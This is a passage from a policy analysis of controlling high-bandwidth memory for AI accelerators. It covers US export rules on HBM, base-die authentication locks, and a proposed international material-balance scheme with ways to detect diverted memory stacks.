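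Hardwareluxx's *Für NVHBM* relays a South Korean press report that Nvidia wants TSMC to make the base die for its custom high-bandwidth memory, even when Samsung supplies the rest of the stack. If all three suppliers used the same base die, Nvidia would have less testing to do before it could buy from all of them. According to the report, TSMC may not be able to make enough of these dies, and Samsung may still hope to win the work for its own foundry.

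Custom stacks would probably be harder to divert as well. A standard stack works with any logic die designed for the JEDEC interface, so Samsung memory can be used with a Huawei processor. A stack with Nvidia's own controller and connections would work only with a logic die designed to match, so an outsider would first have to obtain or work out the specifications.

### A lock in the base die

A foundry could also build a security check into the base die. The closest published proposal is Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory*, which suggests placing an open-source "guarantee chiplet" beneath the HBM stacks. The chiplet would monitor memory traffic and produce evidence of what the accelerator had computed, even if the logic die could not be trusted. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also describes HBM as a promising place for security circuits, because all leading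 accelerators use it and it is hard to make. The circuits would also be easier to carry over between types of accelerator. HBM currently has little or no programmable processing of its own, although Samsung and SK hynix are trying to add some.

These proposals are meant to verify what an accelerator does. To stop an uncertified accelerator from working, the base die would have to withhold data from any logic die that could not prove it came from a certified fab. A certified fab could put a secret key and a signed certificate in each logic die. When the accelerator started up, the base die would send a random number, the logic die would sign it, and the base die would open its data channels only if the signature and certificate were valid.

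Dies in one package can already authenticate each other in a similar way. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Chiplet-Based Platforms*, which promotes products from the chip company Rambus, describes a small security circuit in each die that proves the die's identity to a central circuit, which accepts or rejects it. For a memory lock, the deciding circuit would have to be in the base die, because the processor is the part being checked. It should fit, since ServeTheHome reports that Samsung's custom base die has spare space, which Samsung plans to use for sensors and self-testing.

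A single check at start-up would not be enough, because an outsider could use a genuine logic die to answer the challenge and then connect the unlocked memory to an uncertified one. To prevent this, the logic die and the memory's base die would have to encrypt all traffic between them, at 2 TB/s per stack, which would use power and add some delay. The foundry or memory company would also have to close the test ports after final testing, or an outsider might use them to get around the lock. Key management would be difficult too, because a leaked signing key would let an outsider certify any logic die, and a base die has no network connection through which the key could be revoked.

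The three memory companies would also have to adopt the lock together, since a customer could otherwise buy from whichever one left it out. Even then, the lock would take years to reach the market. SK hynix has said a cooling feature it announced in May 2026 cannot go into any HBM generation already in design. If the same is true of a lock, it would probably first appear in HBM5, which Counterpoint expects around 2029 or 2030. Stacks sold before then would still work with any compatible processor.

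## The United States export rule of December 2024

American law already restricts the sale of HBM. The main instrument is *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. Most of the rule concerns chipmaking equipment, but it also added HBM to the goods that need a licence for sale to China. The bureau reasoned that China's own AI chips relied on imported HBM, so restricting it would slow the country's efforts to make advanced accelerators at home.

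### Memory bandwidth density

Entry 3A090.c of the American control list covers HBM with a memory bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per square millimetre:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth (GB/s) ÷ area (mm²)

The area is the footprint of the stack, or the area of the package if the supplier has packaged the stack on its own. Any DRAM above the threshold counts, including custom designs that don't follow the JEDEC standard. The entry also covers a stack that its maker has attached to a logic chip, if the chip only acts as the stack's control interface, as a base die does.

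An HBM4 stack has a footprint of about 141 mm², so its density is about 14.5 GB/s per mm², about seven times the threshold. Dividing each generation's bandwidth by the threshold gives the area at which a stack's density would drop to the threshold. The last column gives the equivalent area for 3.3 GB/s per mm², a second limit that matters for a licence exception described below.

| Generation | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Area at which density falls to 2 (mm²) | Area at which density falls to 3.3 (mm²) |
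|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 307 | 154 | 93 |
| HBM2E | 461 | 231 | 140 |
| HBM3 | 819 | 410 | 248 |
| HBM3E | 1,254 | 627 | 380 |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 1,024 | 621 |

The bureau wrote that every HBM stack in production in 2024 exceeded the threshold. An HBM3 stack would have to be almost three times the size of an HBM4 stack to fall outside the entry, and even an HBM2 stack running at full speed would have to be larger than an HBM4 stack.

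Ordinary memory falls well below the threshold. For example, an LPDDR package with 64 data pins running at 8.5 Gb/s each moves 68 GB/s, so it would have to be smaller than 34 mm², less than 6 mm on a side, to exceed the threshold. Real packages are larger.

The bureau chose density because a limit on bandwidth alone would have been easy to avoid. A supplier could have sold smaller stacks, each below the limit, and the accelerator maker could have used more of them at little extra cost. This would not work against a density limit, because halving both a stack's bandwidth and its area leaves its density unchanged.

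The measure may still have a gap. On a literal reading, a supplier could mount one HBM3 stack alone in a package 21 mm square, with a density of 1.9. But the buyer would have to remove the stack, and the bureau would probably treat such a package as evasion.

### Who needs a licence

A seller needs a licence to send this memory to Macau or to any country in Country Group D:5, the American list of countries under arms embargo, which includes China. The requirement also covers transfers within those places and the software and technology for making the memory.

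A seller also needs a licence to supply high-bandwidth memory anywhere in the world to a company if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. Huawei therefore cannot avoid the rule by taking delivery at a subsidiary in Europe.

The bureau reviews applications under a presumption of denial if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of the listed places. For other companies that operate there, such as a Korean firm with a plant in China, it presumes approval. Until 31 December 2026, a separate temporary licence lets these foreign companies mount, test and distribute HBM in China if the final user is outside the listed places and has no parent there.

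The memory entry covers fewer countries than the controls on accelerators, which also apply to country groups D:1 and D:4. A seller needs no licence to send loose HBM to those groups unless the buyer is Chinese-owned or another restriction applies.

The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, but sellers did not have to comply with the HBM provisions until 31 December, which gave Chinese buyers four weeks to take further deliveries. Shipments already on their way on 6 January 2025 had until 3 February to arrive, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's slides for exporters, *Revisions/Additions to* (2024).

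### How an American rule reaches South Korean factories

An HBM stack shipped from SK hynix's plant in Icheon to Shenzhen never enters the United States. The bureau claims authority over it through a foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to some goods made abroad with American technology. Several such rules exist, each covering a particular combination of goods and buyers, and the one for advanced computing chips now includes HBM.

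In general, these rules cover a foreign-made product if it is the direct product of controlled American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant in which a major component, such as an etching machine, is the direct product of American technology. If the product is also going to a covered buyer or country, the seller needs a licence, wherever the seller is based.

Almost any advanced chip meets the second test. The Bureau of Industry and Security presumes, in the part of the rule on equipment, that every integrated circuit was made with at least one qualifying American tool, because such tools are common. The same reasoning should hold for memory stacks from Icheon or Pyeongtaek. SK hynix could avoid meeting the test only by building a production line without American tools, which would be slow and expensive.

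South Korea has no country exemption from the rule's controls on chipmaking equipment or HBM. For some equipment, the bureau exempted companies in 33 other countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, and offered similar treatment to countries that adopt equivalent controls. The HBM provisions have no exemption of this kind for any ally. The control on Korean memory therefore rests on American law, which the United States can relax without consulting South Korea. An international agreement would be more durable if South Korea wrote the restriction into its own law.

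### License Exception HBM

Some American and allied companies package less powerful chips in China. The bureau did not want each shipment of memory to wait for a licence, so it created License Exception HBM, which lets sellers who meet several conditions sell without one.

The exception's first condition is a ceiling of 3.3 GB/s per mm² on the memory's bandwidth density. As the table shows, an HBM3 stack would qualify only if it covered at least 248 mm². HBM2E would need an area close to that of an HBM4 stack. HBM2 at its top speed qualifies if it covers more than 93 mm², and slower versions qualify at smaller sizes. In practice, the exception is for older memory. A designer would need about 13 HBM2 stacks to match the 4 TB/s of Huawei's Ascend 950DT.

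To qualify for the exception, the seller must have its headquarters in the United States or a country on a list of close allies, and must have no parent in China or another restricted place. For deliveries to China, the company that designed the finished chip must buy the memory directly. A Chinese designer can qualify unless other rules bar it from receiving the memory. The exception does not cover sales to distributors, and the memory must go straight to the packaging plant. Freight and customs agents may handle it only if the plant has hired them. The plant may not be in a Chinese facility that also produces advanced chips.

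What happens next depends on who owns the packaging plant:

- If its owner has its headquarters in the United States or an allied or partner country, the plant confirms in writing that it packaged the memory and sent the finished chips to the named designer.
- Any other plant, including a Chinese one, must send the finished chips back to the memory seller. The seller counts the stacks inside them and compares the total with the number it shipped.

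In both cases the finished chip must stay below the performance limits for controlled accelerators, but chips from a plant with an American or allied owner may exceed them if the temporary licence covers the work.

If the seller's two counts differ by more than 1 per cent, the seller must resolve the difference before passing the chips on or shipping more memory to that designer or plant. If it cannot, it must report the quantities, the names of the companies and the steps it has taken within 60 days of finding the discrepancy. The bureau expected about ten such reports a year.

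This is a small material balance, a check that the number of stacks sent out equals the number accounted for. It is the closest existing model for the memory accounts that an international agreement would need. A 1 per cent tolerance is strict enough to prevent large diversions, because a dishonest plant that always stayed just within it would have to handle 8 million stacks to divert the 80,000 needed for a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents built from 950DTs.

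The 1 per cent tolerance may be too strict for honest plants, however, because the seller counts only stacks inside finished chips and packaging always ruins some. A plant with losses close to the one package in five that Epoch AI assumed for Huawei would exceed the tolerance on every batch, and the seller would have to accept the plant's account of the scrap or ask to see the broken packages. The bureau set no standard for proving that a stack was scrapped. An agreement that copied the exception would need one, or suppliers would get used to excusing missing stacks.

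### Memory already joined to a processor

The HBM entry stops applying once a manufacturer packages the memory with a logic die whose main function is processing. The package then falls under the accelerator entries, 3A090.a and 3A090.b, which the bureau considers sufficient.

The two export-control entries for AI chips depend on arithmetic speed and die area, not memory. Total processing performance (TPP) is the chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100's TPP is 15,832 and the 950DT's is about 8,000. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is always controlled. Between 1,600 and 4,800, control depends on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the logic dies made on advanced processes. Below 1,600, about a tenth of an H100's TPP, neither entry applies, however much HBM the package holds.

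Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within these limits. Its TPP is about 2,370, just below the 2,400 at which stricter limits begin, but its memory is as fast as the 950DT's. A Chinese company could therefore buy, as part of a finished H20, the kind of memory that Samsung could not sell to it separately. The Trump administration banned exports of the H20 to China early in the president's second term, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026).

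For a foundry mandate, memory inside a finished accelerator matters less than loose stacks because it is already paired with a processor. If that processor came from a certified fab, it would carry the verification features. The exception is memory that someone removes from the package and reuses, which the American rules are not designed to prevent once the chip has been sold.

### A test of the buyer

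The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the rule to slow China's chip industry, so the rule controls memory by destination and ownership. It does not require anyone to show that the processor used with the memory has a location check, a usage limit or any other verification feature.

This test gives the wrong result in two cases when used as a backstop to a foundry mandate. If an uncertified fab operated in a country outside Country Group D:5 and had no Chinese owner, its customers could buy HBM4 from SK hynix without an American licence, unless they were under some other restriction. If China joined an agreement of the kind Scher and colleagues propose and let inspectors into SMIC, Chinese accelerators would carry the agreed features, but licence applications for the memory they needed would still face a presumption of denial.

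The rule also does little to help detect accelerators made outside certified factories. Sellers must put the HBM classification on export invoices, and those who use License Exception HBM must keep their confirmations and give them to the bureau on request. Neither requirement produces a worldwide count of stacks made, shipped and mounted. A Korean supplier that sells to Nvidia's packaging plants in Taiwan does not have to tell the bureau how many stacks went into accelerators.

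Memory made in China also limits the rule's reach. The rule may legally cover some of this memory, since it applies to transfers within China and Chinese factories also use American tools. But the bureau cannot inspect a sale from CXMT to Huawei, and neither company would apply for a licence.

### Whole accelerators for China

In December 2025 Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 belongs to the same generation as the H100 and carries HBM. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, TSMC makes the chips and Nvidia ships them through the United States for inspection and a 25 per cent duty. Officials hoped access to the H200 would slow China's push to make its own chips. Nvidia still could not sell its newer Blackwell and Rubin accelerators to China.

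The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law on 15 January 2026. For exports from the United States to China and Macau, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The bandwidth limit is new, as the earlier accelerator entries had no memory criterion. A chip just inside both limits could still have 2.6 times the TPP of a 950DT and 1.6 times its memory bandwidth.

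Applicants must certify that sales to China will not make American customers wait longer, and that shipments of a product to China will not exceed half of those to customers in the United States. They must also show that the buyer screens its own users to prevent unauthorised remote access. Before export, an independent American laboratory must confirm the chip's specifications, and it may test a sample from each batch. Aarne and Petrie's proposal for inspecting certified chips also relies on random samples, so the H200 trade gives regulators some practice with one part of a foundry mandate. However, the laboratory checks only performance, so an accelerator without any verification features can pass.

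The change applies only to finished accelerators. A different paragraph of the regulations covers HBM sold separately, which still faces a presumption of denial. The US government may therefore let a Chinese company buy an H200 with its HBM but refuse to let it buy the same memory for a Huawei processor. This is consistent with the 2024 rule's aim of holding back Chinese chipmaking. It would also suit a foundry mandate if the accelerators sold to China had verification features.

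These sales have not reversed the shift to Chinese suppliers. The research firm TrendForce expects foreign companies' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34 per cent in 2025 to 21 per cent in 2026, according to the Korea Times.

### Foundry rules, affiliates and the trade truce

The Bureau of Industry and Security has also tightened controls on logic chips. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), published that January, set out checks for foundries and packaging companies. When one of them wants to export certain advanced logic chips, it must presume that they are controlled data-centre chips. The three ways to overcome this presumption involve an approved designer, an approved packaging company or a designer that meets the criteria for authorisation. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) postponed a deadline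 in these provisions from 13 April 2026.

A further rule followed on 16 November 2026, effective three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that it removes two of the ways to overcome the presumption for designers based in, or owned from, China and many other countries. These designers will generally need approval or authorisation. Together, the foundry and memory rules already resemble a mandate with a backstop, but both depend on who the customer is rather than on what can be verified from the chip itself.

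Most of the November rule deals with rented computing. Companies now need a licence to supply accelerators to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre gives Chinese-owned firms access to more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s. The bureau left loose HBM out of this control because a data centre has no use for it. The rule also repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration scheme that sorted countries into tiers, but kept the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, which the control of Korean memory depends on.

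The Affiliates Rule would close a gap in the ownership test. The HBM controls depend on where a buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is located. If two Chinese companies on the Entity List, the American register of restricted firms, hold 30 and 20 per cent of a company in Malaysia, that company may have no Chinese parent. The Affiliates Rule would extend the restrictions on listed firms to any foreign company in which they together own at least 50 per cent. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains this with the same pair of stakes. The change would make it harder to buy memory through a jointly owned front company. The rule considers only ownership, so a company that a listed firm controls through board seats could still fall outside it.

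Sellers do not yet have to apply the Affiliates Rule. The bureau published it on 30 September 2025 and, according to the Federal Register (2025), suspended it from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026. Four days before the suspension was due to end, the bureau extended it to 10 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) links the new date to the trade truce between the United States and China, under which China suspended its restrictions on rare earth exports in return. The rule's text remains in place, and the bureau can bring the rule back without further notice.

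The HBM control has so far survived negotiations between the United States and China. Xi Jinping regularly raised export controls in his talks with President Biden, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Korea Times. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, neither government's account of the summit mentioned export controls. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that controls that were national security issues had not been open to negotiation. Chan attributes this to Beijing's growing confidence in its own chip industry. If he is right, the United States would gain less by trading away the memory rule, because China has less reason to offer anything for it.

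China objected more strongly to the November rule. Its Commerce Ministry said the new restrictions broke the understandings between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. But a week later it extended its own pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and military equipment. On the day the rule came out, Trump defended sales of less advanced chips, saying "Selling the other chips is a good thing, not a bad thing," according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access to AI*.

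## Tying memory sales to certified chips under an international agreement

Under the American rule, whether a company may buy HBM depends mainly on where it and its parent are based. A rule that backs up a foundry mandate would instead depend on whether the logic die to be packaged with the memory is certified. Huawei could buy memory for certified dies made by SMIC, while a Californian company could not buy it for dies made in a fab closed to inspectors.

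Unlike an export ban, which only has to cover sales to the countries and companies it targets, a verification rule has to cover every sale, including SK hynix's sales to Nvidia, because a stack that disappears from any customer's stock could end up in an uncertified accelerator. The United States imposed its ban without South Korea's agreement, but a verification rule works only if all the large suppliers and their governments accept the same definition of a certified die and admit the same inspectors. Scher and colleagues count the right to make and own AI chips under supervision as an incentive to join an agreement, and a supply of the fastest memory would add to that incentive.

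### Memory in existing proposals

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes closest to a control on memory. Article VI requires an international technical body to monitor new AI chips from fabrication to installation in a declared data centre, and it lists HBM fabrication among the activities to monitor. The notes recommend starting with HBM production, logic die fabrication and the later steps of packaging, testing and server assembly. But HBM takes up only one clause of the article and three sentences of the notes, and the draft leaves the monitoring methods and the final list of activities to annexes that negotiators would have to write.

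The draft's sales rules do not fit memory well either. They distinguish AI chips from other advanced chips, meaning integrated circuits made on processes of 28 nanometres or finer. Loose HBM does no AI calculation, so it is not an AI chip. If it counts as an advanced chip, members may sell it freely to each other but need the technical body's approval to sell it to outsiders. A supplier in one member state could therefore sell stacks to a company in another that planned to pair them with dies from a hidden fab. The buyer would be breaking the treaty, but the seller probably would not.

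Whether the draft treaty covers a cluster also depends on the cluster's memory. A cluster must go into a monitored facility if either its arithmetic speed or its accelerator memory exceeds that of 16 H100s, which together hold 1,280 GB. Nine of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs have only 4.5 H100-equivalents of arithmetic, but they hold 1,296 GB, so the treaty would cover them. Scher and colleagues included the memory limit to stop developers from splitting a banned training run across many small clusters. With this limit, 36 stacks are enough to build a covered cluster, compared with 128 under the arithmetic limit alone.

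Koopmanschap and Barten argue that in the worst case governments could halt the production of new AI chips altogether, because there are so few fabs, packaging plants, HBM producers and makers of the most advanced lithography machines. Stopping HBM production would be one way to do this, but it would also stop the certified makers. Of the eight proposals they compare, six would track chip production and three would inspect fabs, but the comparison has no category for memory. It covers only technical feasibility, not whether South Korea would consent or what the suppliers would lose.

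*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a register of the components and machines needed to make advanced chips. Its third tier includes equipment for producing HBM, but not the HBM stacks themselves. The register could reveal a new HBM factory, but it would not show where existing factories send their output. The regulator could punish a company for "mismatched inventories" by cutting off its access to regulated components or imposing sanctions. Of these proposals, this comes closest to a material balance, but the paper does not explain how to calculate one.

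Scher and Thiergart describe three useful measures: a registry of production facilities, documents that follow each component through the supply chain, and fab inspections that include inventory audits. They estimate that governments could start inspecting fabs in less than a year and tracking component parts in one to three years, assuming political will like that of the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart leave the details of tracking chip production to future work. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists restrictions on chipmaking equipment and materials, such as lithography machines and silicon wafers, but does not list memory.

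### A scheme built from these parts

None of these proposals would track a stack of memory from the factory to a finished accelerator. The hypothetical scheme below combines parts of them with features of the American rule, and no government has proposed it.

1. The technical body licenses the chip designers and packaging plants that may receive HBM. Suppliers sell to nobody else, including distributors. Scher and Thiergart describe something similar for AI chips and their major components, a shared export control that would in effect require a licence from an international authority.
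2. The supplier reads the electronic serial number of each stack and enters it in a ledger with the buyer's name. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a hypothetical treaty under which states would report the location and unique identifier of every advanced AI chip, and this step extends the idea to memory. Scher and Thiergart warn that a determined cheat can defeat basic serial numbers, so inspectors would also look for numbers that appear twice.
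3. The supplier releases stacks only against certified logic dies. A certified foundry registers each working die, and the buyer presents the die numbers to the supplier. An accelerator with two logic dies and eight stacks needs four stacks per die, so 10,000 dies would entitle the buyer to 40,000 stacks. The supplier then cancels the die numbers so that the buyer cannot use them again.
4. The packaging plant records which dies and stacks went into each accelerator and enters the accelerator in an international register. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, governments would update their registers of AI chips at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any.
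5. The plant returns broken stacks to the supplier or destroys them in front of an inspector. The draft treaty already has such a rule for AI chips: a broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction, and nobody may salvage its parts without permission.
6. Every 90 days, inspectors calculate a material balance for each supplier, each packaging plant and the whole industry. If a plant cannot explain a shortfall, suppliers stop delivering to it.

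The third step need not delay production much, because the technical body could approve a buyer's volumes when the buyer signs a long-term contract. The supplier would need the die numbers only when it was ready to ship.

The treaty itself would have to require deliveries to stop automatically until the plant had explained the shortfall, so that no member government could protect a cheat by withholding its consent. In Scher and colleagues' draft, an Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, approves challenge inspections, and its proactive decisions need every member's consent. On a plain reading, either government could block an inspection of its own plant and veto the technical body's decisions.

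### The material balance

The calculation in the last step is:

unaccounted = opening stock + made − packaged in registered accelerators − documented scrap − closing stock

A positive result means some stacks are missing. A negative result means inspectors have found more stacks than the records account for, perhaps because a supplier understated its output.

Memory stacks are easier to account for than nuclear material. Inspectors have to measure plutonium dissolved in a tank, which always leaves a small error, but they can count stacks one by one. If every report were honest and accurate, the balance would be exactly zero. In practice, clerks miscount and shipments cross the end of a reporting period, so the agreement would have to decide how large a discrepancy to tolerate.

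If the suppliers made 40 million stacks a year, a round figure for illustration, a 1 per cent discrepancy would be 400,000 stacks, enough for 50,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. The 950DT has four stacks, so the same number would equip 100,000 of them. Those would equal about 50,000 H100s, enough for five clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents. The 1 per cent tolerance in License Exception HBM is therefore much too loose for the whole industry, though it is strict for one plant.

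Inspectors could set a tighter percentage limit for the whole industry than for each plant, because honest errors partly cancel out. If 20 packaging plants each handle two million stacks a year and each miscounts by about 1 per cent in a random direction, the typical error in the total is 20,000 × √20, or about 89,000 stacks. Chance alone would very rarely produce a gap of 400,000, which is 1 per cent of the total. But a dishonest plant could take 20,000 stacks a year without exceeding its own 1 per cent limit. Four such plants could supply a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents in a year, and one plant could do so in four years. Inspectors would therefore have to add up each plant's gaps over time.

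How often balances are done also matters. Epoch AI allows five months for producing a Huawei accelerator and its memory, and a maker who already had stolen stacks would need less time. An annual balance could therefore come months after the accelerators had started running.

### How scrap can hide a diversion

Overstating scrap is the easiest way to hide missing stacks. In the table, packaging plants receive 40 million stacks, lose 5 per cent of them in production and secretly sell 400,000. The table's figures are in millions of stacks.

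| | Scrap recorded truthfully | Scrap overstated |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Made | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Packaged in registered accelerators | 37.6 | 37.6 |
| Documented scrap | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Closing stock | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Unaccounted | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The plants could hide the discrepancy by reporting losses of 6 per cent instead of 5. Inspectors who relied on reported losses would notice only if they knew the true rate to within a percentage point. At the 20 per cent loss rate that Epoch AI assumed for Huawei, true losses would be 8 million stacks, and the plants could hide another 400,000 by overstating their losses by a twentieth.

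The scheme therefore counts a stack as scrap only when someone independent has seen it. If plants had to keep broken packages until an inspector came, one in six of the 2.4 million stacks recorded as scrap would be missing. A random check of 20 entries would have about a 97 per cent chance (1 − (5/6)²⁰) of finding at least one missing stack.

A more careful cheat would replace the missing stacks with failed ones. At a 70 per cent yield, the suppliers would produce about 17 million failed stacks alongside 40 million good ones. A packaging plant could mount 400,000 failed stacks in dummy packages and report them as production losses. To prevent this, the suppliers would have to number every stack before its final test and destroy the failures under the same supervision.

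The logic dies provide another check. When a package fails, the plant loses the package's logic dies as well as its memory stacks. A plant that makes accelerators with two dies and eight stacks should therefore have one dead die for every four dead stacks. To pass off 400,000 stolen stacks as failures, it would need 100,000 dead dies, and the foundry's records would show how many dies it had received. The plant could destroy good dies, but it would have one fewer accelerator to sell for each pair it used this way.

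A plant could also register accelerators that do not exist. To hide 400,000 stacks this way, it would have to invent 50,000 accelerators, about 1 per cent of those registered that year. Aarne and Petrie propose random visits to check that registered owners still have their chips. If inspectors chose 300 of that year's accelerators at random, they would have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one that does not exist.

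Two errors at the start of the accounts are harder to catch. A supplier could understate the number of stacks it made, although wafer counts, bonding-machine logs and, for SK hynix's HBM4, TSMC's sales of base dies would limit the understatement. Owners could also leave stacks out of the first declaration. The draft treaty gives governments 120 days to list their AI clusters, and stacks hidden before the first count would never appear in the accounts. The accounts also would not reveal accelerators that use ordinary memory.

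### Other uses of HBM

Some network equipment, programmable chips and scientific processors also use HBM, and requiring AI verification features in a network switch would make little sense. But a simple exemption would leave a large gap, because a buyer could claim to make network equipment and pass the memory to an uncertified accelerator maker. If exempt products used 2 per cent of the 40 million stacks, that would be 800,000, twice the discrepancy in the example.

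It would be better to exempt these products from the verification features but keep them in the accounts. The technical body would license a named product with a fixed number of stacks, and the maker would register each finished unit. Inspectors could open a sample of units to check that the memory was inside. Most scientific computing would not need an exemption, because many supercomputers use the same accelerators as AI data centres. Scher and colleagues' draft covers any large cluster that could train or run AI, whatever its owner uses it for.

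### Trade secrets and costs

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) calls the trade-off between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements. A state may believe that the openness needed to prove its compliance will make it less secure. Memory companies face a commercial version of this trade-off. The number of failed stacks reveals a supplier's yield, and therefore much about its costs, while its delivery records reveal what its customers plan to build. SK hynix would not want Samsung or Nvidia to see either.

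Inspectors need to know how many memory stacks a factory makes, but not its manufacturing recipes. Under the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving a former missile plant, and X-ray some of them, without entering the plant. That method would not work as well for memory, because the 80,000 stacks needed for a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would take up less than nine litres without packaging, and an employee could carry them out in a rucksack. Inspectors would need cameras and counting machines inside the factory, near the final test.

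The inspectors could still limit the information that leaves the site by keeping the yield figures in the factory and sending the technical body only the discrepancy and the serial numbers of shipped stacks. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) points to the tamper-evident seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency requires for nuclear materials. Suppliers could ship stacks in sealed, numbered trays, so that inspectors along the route would only have to check the seals. The agency already uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote.

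The extra cost to suppliers should be small because they already test every stack and give it a serial number. Under the draft treaty, the members of the Executive Council would pay for the technical body. Packaging plants would have a larger burden because they would have to store broken packages and wait for inspectors. A delay in releasing memory would also be expensive for a customer with logic dies waiting. The technical body could reduce that risk by letting established plants ship first and reconcile their accounts at the next balance, but a dishonest plant could then go unnoticed for up to 90 days.

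### The consent of Seoul and Washington

The scheme cannot work without South Korea, which regulates the companies that make about 83 per cent of the world's HBM. American law can stop SK hynix from selling to a customer, but it does not give inspectors the right to enter its factory in Icheon.

Scher and colleagues' draft gives South Korea little say. The United States and China would make the main decisions, and each could veto the technical body's rules. South Korea would be opening its factories under rules partly controlled by China, whose memory maker CXMT competes with Samsung and SK hynix. The draft allows the council to add members, and Scher and colleagues expect that it might admit states with specific leverage over AI development. South Korea has more of this leverage than most states, and it would be reasonable to give it a permanent seat in exchange for its consent.

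South Korea could also gain sales, because Samsung and SK hynix could sell to Huawei if SMIC's dies qualified. If SMIC remained uncertified, however, the two companies, which run large memory plants in China, would be refusing Chinese customers under a treaty their own government had signed. They could no longer blame Washington for the refusals, and Beijing would have more reason to retaliate.

The United States would have to give up more. Its 2024 rule was meant to slow China's production of advanced accelerators, whereas the scheme would supply memory to any Chinese maker that accepted inspection. Washington would also have to change its policy, because a sale approved by the technical body would still need an American licence. China would have to trust future administrations to keep granting those licences.

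In exchange, the United States would get information that a ban cannot provide. Outsiders now have to estimate how many accelerators Huawei makes. Under the scheme, Huawei would have to register every accelerator that used Korean or American memory, and each would carry the agreed verification features. This is a good bargain if the US government fears secret or uncontrolled training runs, because inspected Chinese accelerators are safer than uninspected ones. A ban remains the better policy if the government fears any growth in Chinese computing power, since the verification features would make little difference to that.

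Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough about AI to accept their treaty. They suggested reaching it in stages, starting with measures to build confidence and transparency. A joint count of HBM by South Korea, the United States and Taiwan could be one such measure. It would cover the three large suppliers and the packaging plants in Taiwan without requiring China's consent or any change to the American ban. It would also show how large normal discrepancies are before anyone had to decide which ones were suspicious.

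### China's memory makers inside or outside the agreement

If China joined, CXMT and XMC would become two more suppliers to inspect, and inspectors would add their output to the balance. They would also have to check that no other Chinese factory was making HBM. Harack and colleagues list proving a negative among the main challenges of AI verification, and it is difficult here because a company can convert an ordinary DRAM factory by adding machines that etch vias and stack dies. Al Ramiah and colleagues' register of HBM equipment would help, since inspectors could trace these machines instead of searching every memory plant.

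Companies could also keep false records. When SK hynix ships memory to TSMC, cheating would require two companies in different countries to falsify the same entry. But CXMT, SMIC and Huawei are all in China, and the government could order them to keep matching false accounts. China could have the same worry about Micron and an American packaging plant. Inspectors would therefore have to check the physical stacks at both ends of a domestic sale. Foreign supply would reduce the problem, because any HBM that Huawei bought from South Korea would also appear in Korean records.

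If China stayed outside the agreement, the members would refuse to sell to SMIC's customers, much as they do now. The balance would still show whether the members' own memory was leaking. But a balance of zero would no longer rule out hidden accelerators, because Huawei could use Chinese-made memory stacks.

Suppose the Chinese factories made two million stacks a year, an invented figure. That would be enough for 500,000 Ascend 950DTs, or about 250,000 H100-equivalents. Tightening the members' tolerance from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would deny Huawei at most 360,000 stacks, but it would still have the two million made in China. Better accounting therefore matters less as Chinese production grows.

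Members could still slow China down by refusing to sell it the machines for making HBM. Article VI of the draft treaty presumes that members will not sell AI chipmaking equipment to outsiders, and its definition of that equipment includes etching, testing and advanced packaging machines. This would preserve the members' lead for a time, but the lead would shrink as Chinese companies improved their own machines and yields. Once CXMT could supply enough stacks for all of SMIC's dies, refusing to sell HBM would deny Huawei only the newest and fastest generations of memory. China would also gain less by joining then, so the members would have more to offer it early, while Huawei is still short of memory.

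## Stockpiled, extracted and smuggled memory

An international count of memory would have to begin with existing stacks, including millions of foreign ones in China that no international body has counted. Chinese companies bought most of them before the American rule of December 2024 took effect, and smugglers have reportedly added more since.

### Buying ahead of the rule

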